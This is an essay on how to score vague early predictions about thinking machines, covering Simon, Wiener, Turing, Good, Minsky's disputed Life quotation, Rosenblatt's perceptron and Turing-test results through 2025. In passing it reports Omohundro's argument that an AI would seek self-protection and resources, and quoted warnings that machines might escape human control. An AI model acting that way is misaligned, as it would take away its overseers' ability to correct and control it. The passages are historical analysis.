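# Methods for scoring vague historical predictions about thinking machines

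## What makes early predictions about thinking machines hard to grade

From the late 1940s to about 1970, the founders of computing, cybernetics and artificial intelligence (AI) published many predictions about machines that would think, learn or slip out of human control. Some people still cite the failures as evidence that AI experts promise too much, while others cite the early warnings as evidence that a few people saw the dangers in time. Both arguments depend on knowing which predictions came true, but the wording of most predictions makes that hard to establish.

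In November 1957 Herbert Simon told a banquet of operations researchers in Pittsburgh that "within ten years a digital computer will be the world's chess champion", unless the rules barred it from competing. He and Allen Newell published the talk as *Heuristic Problem Solving* (1958). Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) reprints the forecasts. Two and a half years after the talk, Wiener wrote in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960) that machines can escape some of their designers' limits, and that when they do, they "may be both effective and dangerous".

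Simon's statement has an event and a deadline. When the deadline passed in November 1967, the world chess champion was still human, and IBM's Deep Blue did not beat Garry Kasparov until 1997, so the statement is false as worded. Norbert Wiener's statement has no deadline and no measure of danger, and because of the word "may", even a long run of harmless machines would not contradict it. His wording gives readers no way to check whether he had more foresight than Simon, though many today will feel that he did.

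Wiener and Simon come up often in this literature, as do Alan Turing, I. J. Good and Marvin Minsky. Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in living organisms and machines. It grew out of his wartime work on anti-aircraft guns. Bynum, in *Norbert Wiener's Vision*, calls it the science of information feedback systems, which use the results of their behaviour to correct it. Simon, an American social scientist, helped write one of the first programs that found proofs of theorems, and later won the Nobel prize in economics. Turing, a British mathematician, proposed in 1950 to replace the question of whether machines can think with the imitation game, a test in which a questioner tries to tell a machine from a person through typed conversation. Good, a British mathematician and codebreaker, argued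 that a sufficiently good machine would design better ones and set off an "explosion" of progress. Minsky was an American pioneer of AI and one of its most confident early spokesmen.

### Four defects

Their predictions tend to go wrong, from a grader's point of view, in four ways:

- The outcome is qualitative. Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, expected that by the end of the century one could "speak of machines thinking without expecting to be contradicted".
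- The date is missing. In U.S. News & World Report's *Machines Smarter Than Men?*, an interview from February 1964, Wiener explained why machines beat their makers at checkers but not yet at chess, and added: "It will be so with chess".
- A hedge, a word such as "may" or "probably", replaces a stated level of confidence. Minsky said in 1961 that "within our lifetime machines may surpass us in general intelligence".
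- The prediction depends on a condition that may never hold. Wiener told the same interviewer that computers might get the upper hand "if we don't take a realistic attitude".

The biggest problem is a missing date. An undated forecast can come true but can never be marked wrong, because the event might still happen later. At a 1961 panel, Minsky offered to bet that the IBM 704, a computer of the day, could eventually read handwriting faster than a person. John Pierce, a research director at Bell Labs, replied, "These are nice bets, but how long do we have to wait?" Luke Muehlhauser (2016) records the exchange in a history of early AI forecasts for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. Loose dates cause a milder form of the same problem. In 1967, Minsky wrote that the problem of creating AI would be substantially solved "within a generation", which a grader could read as twenty years or as thirty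 or more.

A conditional prediction is tested only if its condition is met. If people did take a realistic attitude to computers, and no computer got the upper hand, Wiener's prediction would be neither right nor wrong.

Modern forecasters try to prevent these problems by writing resolution criteria, which state when a prediction counts as having come true or failed. Among the early writers, Turing came closest to doing this. He believed that in about fifty years it would be possible to program computers with a storage capacity of about 10⁹ (a billion binary digits) to play the imitation game so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of identifying the machine correctly after five minutes of questioning. Somebody could run that test, but the prediction still leaves gaps. Turing wrote that such a program would be possible, which is a weaker claim than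 that anyone would write it, and he did not describe an average interrogator. The 70 per cent is part of the event he predicted, and he gave no figure for how confident he was that the event would happen.

Even people who plan to score their own forecasts leave some of them unclear. Miles Brundage, who publishes and scores his AI forecasts, found that most of those he had made for 2017 were objective enough to settle easily. But he had predicted "impressive" progress in one area and had forgotten to specify how to evaluate some numerical forecasts about Atari games, so he asked outside experts for help. Brundage was grading his own forecasts after about a year, whereas Turing's are more than seventy years old and he can no longer be asked what he meant.

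### Forecasts, warnings, plans and possibilities

Some of these statements are hard to grade because the people who made them were not forecasting in the ordinary sense. In *How We're Predicting AI*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) define a prediction broadly, as anything that constrains expectations of the future, so that believing it changes what a person expects. They sort AI predictions under this definition into four types.

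Timeline and outcome predictions give the date of a milestone, such as a machine passing Turing's test by 2000. Scenarios are conditional predictions, such as that mass unemployment will follow if someone builds a human-level AI (one comparable to a person in all areas of cognitive performance) that is cheap to run and easy to copy. Plans are narrower conditionals, claims that a certain course of action would succeed if someone took it, such as building an AI by scanning a human brain and simulating the scan. The last type, issues and metastatements, includes claims that an approach faces some obstacle or cannot work at all, and general claims about the whole field. Wiener's remark that "complete subservience and complete intelligence do not go together" is an example of this type.

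One passage can contain several types of prediction. In 1962 Good set out a plan to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard, then at greater expense one with that of a baby, then to educate it, teach it its own construction and ask it to design a better machine. He added a scenario in which an explosive development in science would follow, and guessed that it would all happen by 1978. A grader who scores only the date will record a failure. But the scenario can be judged only if its condition is met, and the plan only if somebody tries it. Good was also least committed to the date, which he introduced with the words "for what it is worth".

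This scheme has no separate category for warnings. A warning is usually a scenario with advice attached, and the person who gives it hopes the bad outcome will not happen. If people listen, the evidence that would have proved the warning right never appears. A warning can also be read as a weak or a strong claim. In *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014) draw this distinction in Steve Omohundro's 2008 argument that an AI built only to play chess well would still be driven to protect itself and acquire resources. The weak claim is that AI systems could develop such drives, and the strong claim is that they very likely would. They find the weak claim nearly certain, but the strong one needs several further assumptions, including that an AI would pursue its goals far more single-mindedly than most people do. Omohundro's paper therefore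 does better as a warning than as a forecast. Wiener's "may be dangerous" can be split the same way, and a grader who credits him with the strong claim on evidence for the weak one overstates his accuracy.

Statements that something is possible are even safer for the person who makes them, because a single success would prove them right but failures can never prove them wrong. In *Man-Computer Symbiosis* (1960), the psychologist and computer scientist J. C. R. Licklider conceded that it seemed "entirely possible that, in due course" machines would outdo the human brain in most of its functions, because he wanted to avoid an argument with AI enthusiasts. Such statements still deserve some credit. By Armstrong and Sotala's definition, they constrain the expectations of anyone who thought the thing impossible, as many people did in 1960. Wiener was writing against what he took to be the ordinary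 person's view, that nothing can come out of a machine unless someone has put it there. His claim that machines can show originality had real content for readers who held that view.

When a statement is only partly checkable, Armstrong and Sotala advise graders to extract the checkable part and state it clearly, even if the author might object. Their example is the philosopher J. R. Lucas, who argued in 1961 that AI is impossible because a machine could not recognise the truth of a certain sentence about itself. They replace this with the more modest prediction that self-reference will cause problems for the builders of advanced AI. This version is testable, but it is also much more likely to be true than what Lucas wrote, so the rewording raises his chance of a good mark. Armstrong and Sotala recognise this risk and ask graders to use the most reasonable testable version of a claim, whether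 or not they like the person who made it.

### What Muehlhauser found in 2019

Early AI forecasts share most of these problems with long-range forecasts in general. In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, Muehlhauser (2019) tried to learn how accurate forecasts of ten years or more tend to be. He looked for systematic reviews of old forecasts, considered grading some collections himself, and commissioned a new study from researchers who had already run a large one. His main finding was that he could learn little from these exercises, and he gave seven reasons.

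The first difficulty is imprecise wording. A 1964 forecast that by 2000 automation would have advanced "from many menial robot services to sophisticated, high-IQ machines" is hard to grade because nobody can say how many services count as many, or whether a machine that only plays chess has a high IQ. A 1972 forecast that atmospheric carbon dioxide would reach 380 parts per million by 2000 is easy to grade because it has no such ambiguity. A grader can still give a verdict on a vague prediction if every reasonable interpretation leads to the same one.

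Even a precisely worded prediction can be hard to grade, because the outcome data may be missing. A 1967 forecast put the number of Americans aged 14 and over in 2000 at about 232 million. The commissioned study found two sources to check it against, but they disagreed substantially, and one counted only people aged 15 and over.

The third obstacle is that early writers on thinking machines seldom stated their confidence as a number. Without numbers, it is impossible to test a forecaster's calibration, which is the match between how confident the forecaster was and how often such forecasts came true. Muehlhauser points out that a record of half right and half wrong looks good for someone who claimed 50 per cent confidence and bad for someone who claimed 90. The test also needs many predictions, which these writers seldom made, because a single hit or miss is compatible with almost any level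 of confidence.

A forecaster may also have a good record because the questions were easy, so a grader wants a baseline, a simple forecast to compare the record with. The baseline could be a poll of educated people taken at the time, or a straight continuation of the existing trend. Muehlhauser found that such comparisons were rarely available for old long-range forecasts. A grader could also compare forecasters with random guessing. The psychologist Philip Tetlock could do that in his studies of political experts because he gave them fixed answers to choose from, so a guesser had a one-in-two or one-in-three chance of being right.

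Simon's audience had no such menu, but a crude baseline for chess is easy to build afterwards. Someone who knew nothing about computers and predicted every December that no machine would beat the world champion within ten years would have been right all thirty times from 1957 to 1986. A sceptic of the 1960s who made the same forecast therefore earns little credit for skill. The baseline eventually failed, without any warning to the person using it.

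Weak incentives also make early predictions hard to grade. The people who ran most long-range forecasting exercises had no plan to check the results, and the forecasters seldom competed on the same questions. Early writers on AI also had aims besides accuracy. In his introduction to Turing's paper, the philosopher Jack Copeland quotes Turing's friend Robin Gandy, who said that Turing meant it less as a contribution to philosophy than "as propaganda". Gandy's remark suggests that Turing chose the wording of his forecast partly to persuade, though it doesn't mean the forecast was insincere.

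The last two obstacles limit what anyone can learn from the grades. Few studies could show why some forecasters were more accurate than others, and Muehlhauser could not tell how far results from one kind of forecasting apply to another. Both problems are acute when comparing Simon with Wiener. If one of them was more accurate, the cause could be temperament, choice of subject or luck, and two careers are too few to tell which.

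Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024), in *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics*, analysed 5-, 10- and 25-year forecasts that experts had made in 1988 and 1997, and found that specialists beat generalists at predicting the spread of nuclear weapons. Researchers can therefore grade 25-year forecasts if they ask precise questions and collect probabilities at the start. No one did this for thinking machines in the 1950s, so graders have to supply the precise questions and the probabilities afterwards.

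### The order of work

Scoring vague predictions takes five steps: collect the predictions, read them, convert them to numbers, judge them and add up the results. One of Good's predictions illustrates each step. In 1965 he wrote that it was "more probable than not" that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century, meaning a machine that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever.

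The grader first collects the sentence and any related predictions. According to Muehlhauser's 2016 history, Good had guessed 1978 in a 1962 paper, and in 1970 he moved the date to about 1994, give or take ten years. The grader then reads the sentence to decide what would satisfy the definition, for example whether a machine that surpassed everyone at mathematics but not at conversation would qualify. To convert the statement to numbers, the grader takes the end of 2000 as the deadline and replaces "more probable than not" with a probability above one half. Judging is easy in this case because no machine in 2000 came near the definition on any reading.

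Tallying a forecaster's hits and misses is difficult. A single miss counts much more against Good if he meant a probability of 95 per cent than if he meant 55 per cent. His forecasts of 1962, 1965 and 1970 are also versions of one belief, revised over time, so a grader who counts them as three separate failures will make his record look worse than it was.

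## Which predictions survive to be graded

Good's 1965 sentence reached modern graders because he published it, later writers quoted it, and readers found it striking enough to remember. Most early opinions about thinking machines went unpublished, unquoted or forgotten, so the surviving predictions are a biased sample of what people expected, and careful grading cannot recover the missing ones.

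### Who speaks in public

People who expected thinking machines soon had more reason to say so than people who expected them late or never. AI Impacts, a research project that collects AI forecasts, offers five explanations, two of them about motive, in *Publication biases toward shorter predictions*. People like to state beliefs they think others do not hold, which favours both very early and very late dates. They also talk more about events that worry them, and someone who expects human-level AI in ten years has more to worry about than someone who expects it in a hundred.

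Datasets sometimes leave out forecasts that something will not happen by a given date, which AI Impacts calls reverse predictions. The inventor Ray Kurzweil and the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor bet on whether a machine would pass Turing's test by 2029. An early version of a dataset compiled for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) included Kurzweil's "yes" as a prediction but left out Kapor's "no". The same dataset held several estimates of 70 years from people who had apparently had to choose between "within 70 years", "much later" and "never". The date therefore came mostly from the question, and the collectors kept the first answer but left out the other two.

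A collector can correct that mistake, but not a subtler version of it. Suppose ten authors write books about the year 2050, and each expects human-level AI in a different decade of the century. The authors who expect it before 2050 will mention it, but the others will probably leave it out, so the collector will have no record of their predictions.

The fifth reason is that optimists about AI are more likely to become AI researchers. AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts* finds that people in the MIRI dataset who work on artificial general intelligence (AI with broad human-like abilities) gave median dates about two decades earlier than other AI researchers. Greater expertise could also explain the difference, so AI Impacts treats the gap as a rough upper limit on the bias. It estimates the combined effect of the publication biases at less than a decade, based on a comparison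 with surveys.

Most of those data are recent, but the early literature has the same problem. In his 2016 history, Muehlhauser found that the vast majority of early AI publications don't estimate how fast the field would move. He suggests that many of their authors may have been sceptics who saw no reason to write about the field's pace.

Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, was a partial exception. In 1961 he called it "almost certain" that within a decade engineers would have components that shrank circuits as much as transistors had when they replaced vacuum tubes. Integrated circuits did so on time. In 1963 he expected remarkable advances within ten or twenty years in heuristic programming, which uses rules of thumb to search for solutions. He expected few spectacular results from simulated networks of nerve cells in the same period, unless neurophysiology made a breakthrough.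 These forecasts have clearer deadlines than most of the famous ones, but they are less dramatic. Muehlhauser found Shannon's doubts through the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a critic of AI who had cited Shannon in 1965.

### Minsky and *Life* magazine

Later writers choose which statements to repeat. Sometimes the wording they repeat is in doubt, and often they drop the context. For example, Simon's 1960 prediction that within twenty years machines would be capable of "any work that a man can do" usually appears without his account of the jobs in which people would keep an advantage.

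The best-known case comes from *Life* magazine of 20 November 1970. *Shaky, the first electronic person* (Darrach, 1970) described a robot at the Stanford Research Institute. Darrach reported that Marvin Minsky told him "with quiet certitude" that "in from three to eight years" there would be a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being. The machine would be able to read Shakespeare, grease a car, play office politics, tell a joke and have a fight. It would then start to educate itself, reach genius level in a few months, and have incalculable powers a few months after that. Darrach wrote that other AI researchers found this timetable somewhat wishful, and that a common reply was "give us 15 years".

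This forecast is unusually easy to grade because it has an event, a deadline and a tone of near certainty. If Minsky made it, it had failed by the end of 1978. But he denied making it, and Muehlhauser collected evidence of his denials. Pamela McCorduck, a historian of AI, wrote that Minsky produced "a long rebuttal and denial" of the quotations. Another historian, Daniel Crevier, wrote that Minsky vehemently denied the statement when he saw it in print and issued a letter denouncing the article. In an interview published in 1997, Minsky called the quotation "made up".

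Bert Raphael, one of the leaders of the robot project, accused Darrach of inventing much more. He told McCorduck that many quotations in the article "were imaginary or completely out of context". He also said Darrach never saw the robot work, because the laboratory was changing computer systems throughout Darrach's visit. The article opens with a scene in which the robot rolls down a corridor at about four miles an hour, looks into each room, and pushes a ramp against a platform so it can climb up and shove off a block.

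Raphael's testimony damages Darrach's credibility, but it is not direct evidence about a conversation with Minsky, who worked elsewhere, at MIT. Raphael also had a motive to distance his laboratory from an embarrassing article. Darrach's plain errors are better evidence because readers can check them without trusting either man. He misspelled the robot Shakey's name throughout and called Alan Turing "Ronald". He also wrote that with the right equipment Shakey could travel about the moon for months without instructions from earth, whereas Crevier noted that it could barely get down a straight corridor.

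There is also reason to doubt Minsky's account. In the 1997 interview he said that in 1970 he had believed in "realism". As an illustration, he cited a remark by the AI pioneer John McCarthy that an intelligent system would take from four to four hundred years. Muehlhauser could not find Minsky endorsing that view before 1981, or McCarthy saying anything similar before 1977, when his range was five to 500 years. Minsky may have remembered his old opinions as more cautious than they were. His 1967 forecast of success "within a generation" seems optimistic, although a generation is much longer than eight years. Muehlhauser also did not find the rebuttal, so it is unclear whether Minsky objected to the dates, the description of the machine or the whole passage.

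Minsky promptly denied the quotation, Darrach was a careless reporter, and nobody has produced notes or a recording. A grader should therefore record the sentence as Darrach's attribution to Minsky, mark it as disputed, and leave it out of Minsky's main score. A second score can include it, and if that changes the verdict on Minsky, the grader should publish both scores. The 1967 sentence, which Minsky published himself, is better evidence for the charge that he was too optimistic.

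A grader who sets aside the timetable because Darrach was unreliable must also set aside the parts of the article that make Minsky look wise. For example, Darrach quoted him as warning that once computers got control "we might never get it back", and that with luck they might keep people as pets.

Some collections omit the dispute. Boys Who Cried AI's *Marvin Minsky*, an entry in an online archive of AI predictions, treats the sentence as Minsky's own, gives 1978 as the predicted arrival and marks the case closed. It attributes the failure to stalled progress in symbolic AI, which tried to build intelligence from explicit rules and symbols. That reasonably explains why no such machine existed in 1978, but it explains Minsky's error only if he made the prediction.

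### Rosenblatt, the Navy and the newspapers

Writers have combined several people's claims about the perceptron under one name. Frank Rosenblatt, a psychologist at the Cornell Aeronautical Laboratory in Buffalo, designed the perceptron as a simplified model of the brain. It was a network of artificial nerve cells that learned to sort patterns by changing the strength of its connections. The Office of Naval Research, which paid for the work, presented the perceptron to reporters in Suitland, Maryland, in July 1958.

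According to Dobson and Mosteirin's *Perceptron* (2025), the reporters probably saw only a software simulation running on the Weather Bureau's IBM 704 computer. The program took in punched cards with a square on the left or the right and learned to tell them apart after 30 or 40 examples. It then sorted them with 97 per cent consistency over 100 trials.

The forecasts in the newspapers went far beyond this. Dobson and Mosteirin quote some of them from the *New York Times*. Visionary Marketing's *Perceptron* (2024), a business blog's retelling of the same *Times* story, adds the Navy's expectations, though its wording is loose and a grader should check it against the newspaper. Rosenblatt (1958) also described the machine himself that summer, in his laboratory's magazine. Sorted by speaker, the claims look like this:

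| Claim | Who made it | How to enter it |
|---|---|---|
| It would be possible "in principle" to build brains that reproduce themselves and are conscious of their existence | Rosenblatt, as the *Times* reported him | A possibility, with no date |
| Later perceptrons will recognise people, call out their names and translate speech instantly | Unknown: the *Times* wrote only "it was predicted" | A forecast with no named author |
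| The machine will walk, talk, see, write, reproduce itself and be aware of its own existence | The Navy, according to Visionary Marketing | A sponsor's forecast, with no date |
| The first perceptron will be ready in about a year and cost about $100,000 | The Navy, according to Visionary Marketing | A plan with a deadline and a budget |
| There will be no practical applications "in the immediate future" | Rosenblatt, in his own article | A cautious forecast with a vague date |

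Rosenblatt did not make the wildest claim himself, but he did exaggerate. In his article, he announced that "we are now about to witness the birth" of a machine that could recognise its surroundings "without any human training or control". A reporter for the *Christian Science Monitor* used almost the same phrase. Dobson and Mosteirin treat it as the reporter's mistake, but Rosenblatt's article suggests that the reporter got it from him. Rosenblatt also hedged in the same article, saying the next stage might take "two years or ten years".

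The Navy was sometimes more cautious than Rosenblatt. In October 1958, the Office of Naval Research's *Naval Research Reviews* printed another version of his article, which omitted the opening announcement of a birth and noted that the system "now exists only in concept". Marshall Yovits, who worked with Rosenblatt from the Navy's research office, disliked calling the machine a brain. Rosenblatt told the *New Yorker* that December that Yovits disapproved of "all the loose talk" about mechanical brains.

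In *Principles of Neurodynamics*, Rosenblatt (1962) blamed the press, comparing the newspapers of 1958 to "a pack of happy bloodhounds" and citing an Oklahoma headline about a Frankenstein monster. He admitted his preliminary reports had lacked mathematical rigour, but insisted that the perceptron was a brain model, not an invention for recognising patterns. Dobson and Mosteirin think he was probably being defensive, since he had courted reporters himself and given public demonstrations. His later account, like Minsky's, is weak evidence of what he meant at the time. In Rosenblatt's case, though, a grader can use an article he wrote and signed in the same summer as the press reports.

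### What readers remember

A wildly wrong forecast makes a better story than a roughly right one. Suppose a field makes 100 forecasts and 60 come true. If people remember 5 per cent of the successes and 30 per cent of the failures, they remember 3 successes and 12 failures. Only 20 per cent of the remembered forecasts came true, compared with 60 per cent of all the forecasts.

Selection can also make a lucky guesser look skilled to anyone who doesn't hear about the other guessers. If 64 people each answer six yes-or-no questions by tossing a coin, the chance that at least one gets all six right is nearly two in three.

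Both effects appear in the history of AI. Muehlhauser concludes that AI hype peaked from 1956 to 1973, and he finds that Simon, Good and Minsky published over-optimistic predictions. After about 1973, few experts discussed human-level AI as a medium-term possibility. A second wave of enthusiasm in the early 1980s was mainly about expert systems, programs that imitate a specialist's decisions in a narrow field. But he also finds that people commonly exaggerate the hype of the first period because they rely on a few quotations that are doubtful or look different in context. More cautious statements from the same years get less attention. In 1960, Licklider guessed that people would work in partnership with computers for about fifteen years before machines could do much thinking alone, then added that it might be "10 or 500". In a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists, 27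 per cent expected machines with adult human intelligence within twenty years, and 42 per cent thought it would take more than fifty.

Critics repeated the boldest claims to make the whole field look foolish, including researchers who had made no such claims. *Artificial Intelligence*, an issue of the journal *Daedalus*, describes how early advocates who suggested that vast machine intelligence was close made themselves "hostage to critics".

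The sceptics benefited from the same process. Muehlhauser read Dreyfus's 1965 attack on AI and judged it largely correct, for roughly the right reasons. He also tried a 1961 critique by the librarian Mortimer Taube, but stopped after four chapters because he found them so unpersuasive. Taube seemed to argue that machine learning was impossible, even though he admitted that some programs had learned to play checkers. Dreyfus is much more famous than Taube, and a reader who knows only Dreyfus's work will think the early sceptics were better forecasters than they were.

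A prediction's reputation can also reverse over time. By the early 1970s, the perceptron's backers seemed to have oversold it. Dartmouth's *A Forgotten Pioneer of AI, Recovered Through Poetry and Biography* (2026) presents Rosenblatt as an important thinker whom history neglected, now that networks descended from his are part of large language models. The anonymous forecast in the *Times* about recognising people and translating speech would have been embarrassing in 1975 but looks farsighted today. It gave no date for these abilities to arrive, so the verdict depends on when it is graded.

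### Building a fairer sample

The easiest remedy is to go back to the original text. Muehlhauser often found discrepancies between primary and secondary sources, and even careful writers introduce new ones. He himself transcribed the *Life* passage as saying that Minsky's machine "will be able to educate itself", where Darrach printed "will begin to educate itself". Dobson and Mosteirin at one point date the Suitland demonstration to 1959, although the newspaper reports they cite are from July 1958. A one-year error matters when the forecast is that something will be ready in about a year.

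The grader needs to choose the corpus, the set of texts to search, before reading any of them for predictions. Otherwise the list of quotations may be biased, and checking the quotations won't correct that. The corpus might be every paper from a series of conferences, or all of one writer's non-fiction. The research firm Arb faced this choice when it sampled the predictions of three science-fiction writers.

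Muehlhauser's analysis of 65 published forecasts shows the risk of searching without such a rule. Only five came from the earliest AI scientists. Another 18 came from a close-knit group of futurists who emerged in the 1990s, and 23 came from one man's interviews in 2011 and 2012. Contractors working with MIRI had assembled the original collection, and MIRI had links to both the futurists and the website that published most of the interviews. Muehlhauser suspects that people with other contacts, for example in machine learning, might have found quite different forecasts.

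Once the corpus is fixed, the grader logs every forecast in it, including dull ones and forecasts that something will not happen. Each entry needs the exact words, the date, the speaker and the person who reported them. Most lists have one entry for the *Life* article, but this method produces several. Besides the disputed sentence, the article includes the estimate of "15 years" from Minsky's unnamed colleagues. Darrach predicts in his own voice that the chess program Mac Hack will "probably master the masters" in four or five years, which lists should not attribute to Minsky. Simon, usually remembered as an optimist, warns that the work ethic might crumble too fast and leave masses of people with "the diseases of leisure".

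The log should also count the texts that contain no forecast. These texts cannot show what their authors privately expected, but counting them shows how small a part of the field the graded forecasts represent.

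## Literal and charitable readings of the same passage

Two careful graders can score the same sentence differently, even when they work from the exact words in the log. A literal grader holds the prediction to its wording, including every stated part and date. A charitable grader looks for the most reasonable claim the author could have meant and gives credit for near misses. Turing's 1950 forecast about the imitation game is a good case for comparing the two readings because it includes several numbers and researchers have since run experiments close to the one he described.

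### From passage to claim

Turning a passage into something checkable takes five steps, in this order:

1. Isolate the sentence that contains the prediction.
2. Restore its context, by reading enough of the source to learn what the author meant by the terms and whether a date or condition appears elsewhere.
3. List the parts: the event, the date, any threshold and any conditions.
4. Write resolution criteria that name the evidence that would settle the claim.
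5. Look at the outcome.

The grader checks the outcome last because starting from it would let them pick the definition that gives the verdict they prefer, and hindsight bias makes this easy to do without noticing. In Armstrong and Sotala's method, graders also settle on the most reasonable testable version of a prediction first, and "the truth-testing will come later".

A grader can reword a prediction to suit their sympathies. The philosopher Arthur Schopenhauer's guide to winning disputes begins with two ways of doing this, stretching an opponent's claim until it is easy to attack and shrinking your own until it is easy to defend. An admirer could shrink Turing's forecast to "computers will one day fool some people", and a critic could stretch it to "machines will be as intelligent as people by 2000", though Turing wrote neither.

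Rewording a claim to make it testable usually weakens it, even when the rewording is honest. Armstrong and Sotala give the example of Bruce Edmonds's argument that no intelligence can outperform all others in every circumstance. The argument allows for a program that beats every human in every situation a human would ever meet, so its testable version excludes almost nothing, even though the original seems at first to rule out AI.

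One suggested test for predictions by non-experts is to ask whether the claim would seem more convincing if it came from the Archbishop of Canterbury, Warren Buffett or the Unabomber. A grader can test a reading in the same way. An allowance that seems fair for Turing but not for a writer the grader dislikes is favouritism.

### Turing's two forecasts

The imitation game forecast in Turing's paper has four conditions: a date about fifty years away, a storage capacity of about 10⁹, five minutes of questioning, and an average interrogator who is right no more than 70 per cent of the time.

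The rest of Turing's paper clears up some of the doubts about the conditions in his prediction. Near the end, he wrote that the only satisfactory support for his view would come from running the experiment when the century was over, so a grader can set the deadline at the end of 2000. The storage he specified, a billion binary digits (bits), is about 125 megabytes, some 6,000 times the capacity of the Manchester computer he was using. He wrote that he would be surprised if the game needed more.

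A later remark by Turing helps interpret the phrase "average interrogator". *Has AI Succeeded?* (Rapaport, 2026) quotes him as saying in 1952 that the members of a jury "should not be expert about machines".

The rules of the game are less clear. Turing began with a game in which a man pretends to be a woman while a woman tries to help the interrogator, and then asked what would happen if a machine took the man's part. In the lecture *What Next?*, Gray (1999) took this to mean that the computer pretends to be a woman. *The status and future of the Turing test* (2001) defends the more common reading, in which the interrogator only has to tell a machine from a person. The experiments below use this reading.

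Turing also predicted that by the end of the century "the use of words and general educated opinion" would have changed so much that people could speak of machines thinking without expecting to be contradicted. This forecast needs its own grade, because a machine could win the game while most people still refused to say that it thinks. It is also harder to test. A poll is the obvious way to measure educated opinion, but Turing had dismissed as absurd the use of a Gallup poll to settle what "think" means.

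The criteria for the game could therefore require that, by the end of 2000, someone has a program that needs roughly a billion bits of storage, and that non-expert interrogators who question it and a person for five minutes pick out the person no more than 70 per cent of the time. The criteria also need a minimum number of games. Turing gave none, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test* says only that it would have to be reasonably large. If interrogators are right about 70 per cent of the time, the margin of error is about 16 percentage points with 30 games and 3 points with 1,000.

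### The verdict at the end of 2000

In early 2000, Dartmouth College hosted the Loebner contest, an annual competition for conversational programs. *College hosts computer IQ contest* (2000), a report in the student newspaper The Dartmouth, put the judges' accuracy at 91 per cent after five minutes and 93 per cent after 15. Turing had predicted no more than 70 per cent. The judges ranked six programs and four people from most to least human, which was not quite Turing's format. *The status and future of the Turing test* nevertheless treats the result, along with the absence of any serious competitors from AI research, as disconfirming his forecast.

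That absence gives Turing's defenders an argument. He said only that such a program would be possible, and perhaps a large, well-funded team could have written one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the contest entrants were aiming only at the minor prize for the year's best program. Turing had estimated that about sixty programmers might finish the job in fifty years if they wasted nothing, and nobody had attempted a project of that size.

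This argument fails in context, because Turing expected an experiment at the century's end to support his view, and nobody can run that experiment without a program. In 1999, Gray also thought existing software was not on course to pass within the next decade. The forecast about the game was therefore false in 2000 on either reading.

Gray was kinder about the storage figure, calling Turing's technology forecast "astonishingly accurate, if a little pessimistic" because a typical computer by then had the required capacity. Turing deserves some credit for expecting engineering to keep up. But he was estimating how much storage the game would need, and in 2000 no program of any size could play it well enough to test that estimate.

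Gray's comment on educated opinion was that "few people characterize computers as intelligent". This is one expert's impression rather than a survey finding, and it uses the word "intelligent", not "thinking". Still, probably no one in 2000 could have said that computers think without expecting an argument.

### Eugene Goostman

In June 2014, the University of Reading's *Turing Test success marks milestone in computing history* announced that a program called Eugene Goostman had passed the test at the Royal Society in London by convincing 33 per cent of 30 judges that it was human. A judge writing in Communications of the ACM described five five-minute sessions, each with a person on one side of the screen and a program on the other, which is close to Turing's design. Imperial College London's *DoC Professor disputes whether computer 'Eugene Goostman' passed Turing Test* gives the count as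 ten of the 30 judges, so at most 20, or 67 per cent, identified the program correctly.

The sample is much too small to show that Turing's forecast came true 14 years late, as the result would suggest at face value, and Goostman was the best of five programs. Suppose each of the five had a 25 per cent chance of fooling a judge, which is below Turing's mark. A given program would then have about a 20 per cent chance of fooling ten or more of 30 judges, and the chance that at least one of the five would do so is about two in three.

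According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a program called PC Therapist fooled half its judges in 1991, and Cleverbot fooled a larger share in 2011, both in very small trials. To be consistent, a grader who accepts Goostman on a count of ten judges has little reason to reject PC Therapist, and would have to conclude that Turing's forecast came true nine years early. Reading's organisers stressed that their judges could talk about anything, which is an improvement on contests with set topics, but the sample was still small.

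The chatbot Eugene Goostman posed as a 13-year-old boy, and its creator said the age made gaps in its knowledge seem reasonable. Turing's wording does not forbid posing as a child, so a literal grader has to allow it. A charitable grader might not, because Turing wrote elsewhere in the paper about imitating an adult mind. A charitable reading can therefore make a prediction harder to fulfil.

### The 2025 experiment

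*Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025) provided much better evidence. Jones and Bergen recruited 126 undergraduates and 158 paid online participants, who played 1,023 games. In each game, an interrogator chatted for five minutes with a person and a program at the same time, then decided which was the person. Jones and Bergen registered their plan in advance and tested four systems, including ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s. In some games, they told the language models to adopt the persona of a shy young person who knew internet slang.

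Some Turing test studies report how often interrogators took the program for the person. Subtracting that percentage from 100 gives the rate of correct identification, which is what Turing forecast.

| System | Taken for the person (%) | Correctly identified (%) | Within Turing's 70%? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 73 | 27 | Yes |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B with persona | 56 | 44 | Yes |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B without persona | 38 | 62 | Yes |
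| GPT-4.5 without persona | 36 | 64 | Yes |
| ELIZA | 23 | 77 | No |
| GPT-4o | 21 | 79 | No |

Accounts of the experiment emphasise how badly the models did without a persona. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen says that the models may lack the ability to work out what would make them seem human. That matters if the standard is being indistinguishable from people, but both models met Turing's figure even without the persona. Turing was also predicting what people could program a computer to do, and writing a persona for it is part of programming it.

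Surprisingly, interrogators identified ELIZA only 77 per cent of the time, although the Dartmouth judges of 2000 had been 91 per cent accurate against much newer programs. The formats differed, but the judges probably did too. Students and online workers seem closer to Turing's "average interrogator" than contest judges are, so the 91 per cent may overstate how far the programs of 2000 were from his mark. That doesn't make the forecast correct, because ELIZA also fell short of the mark.

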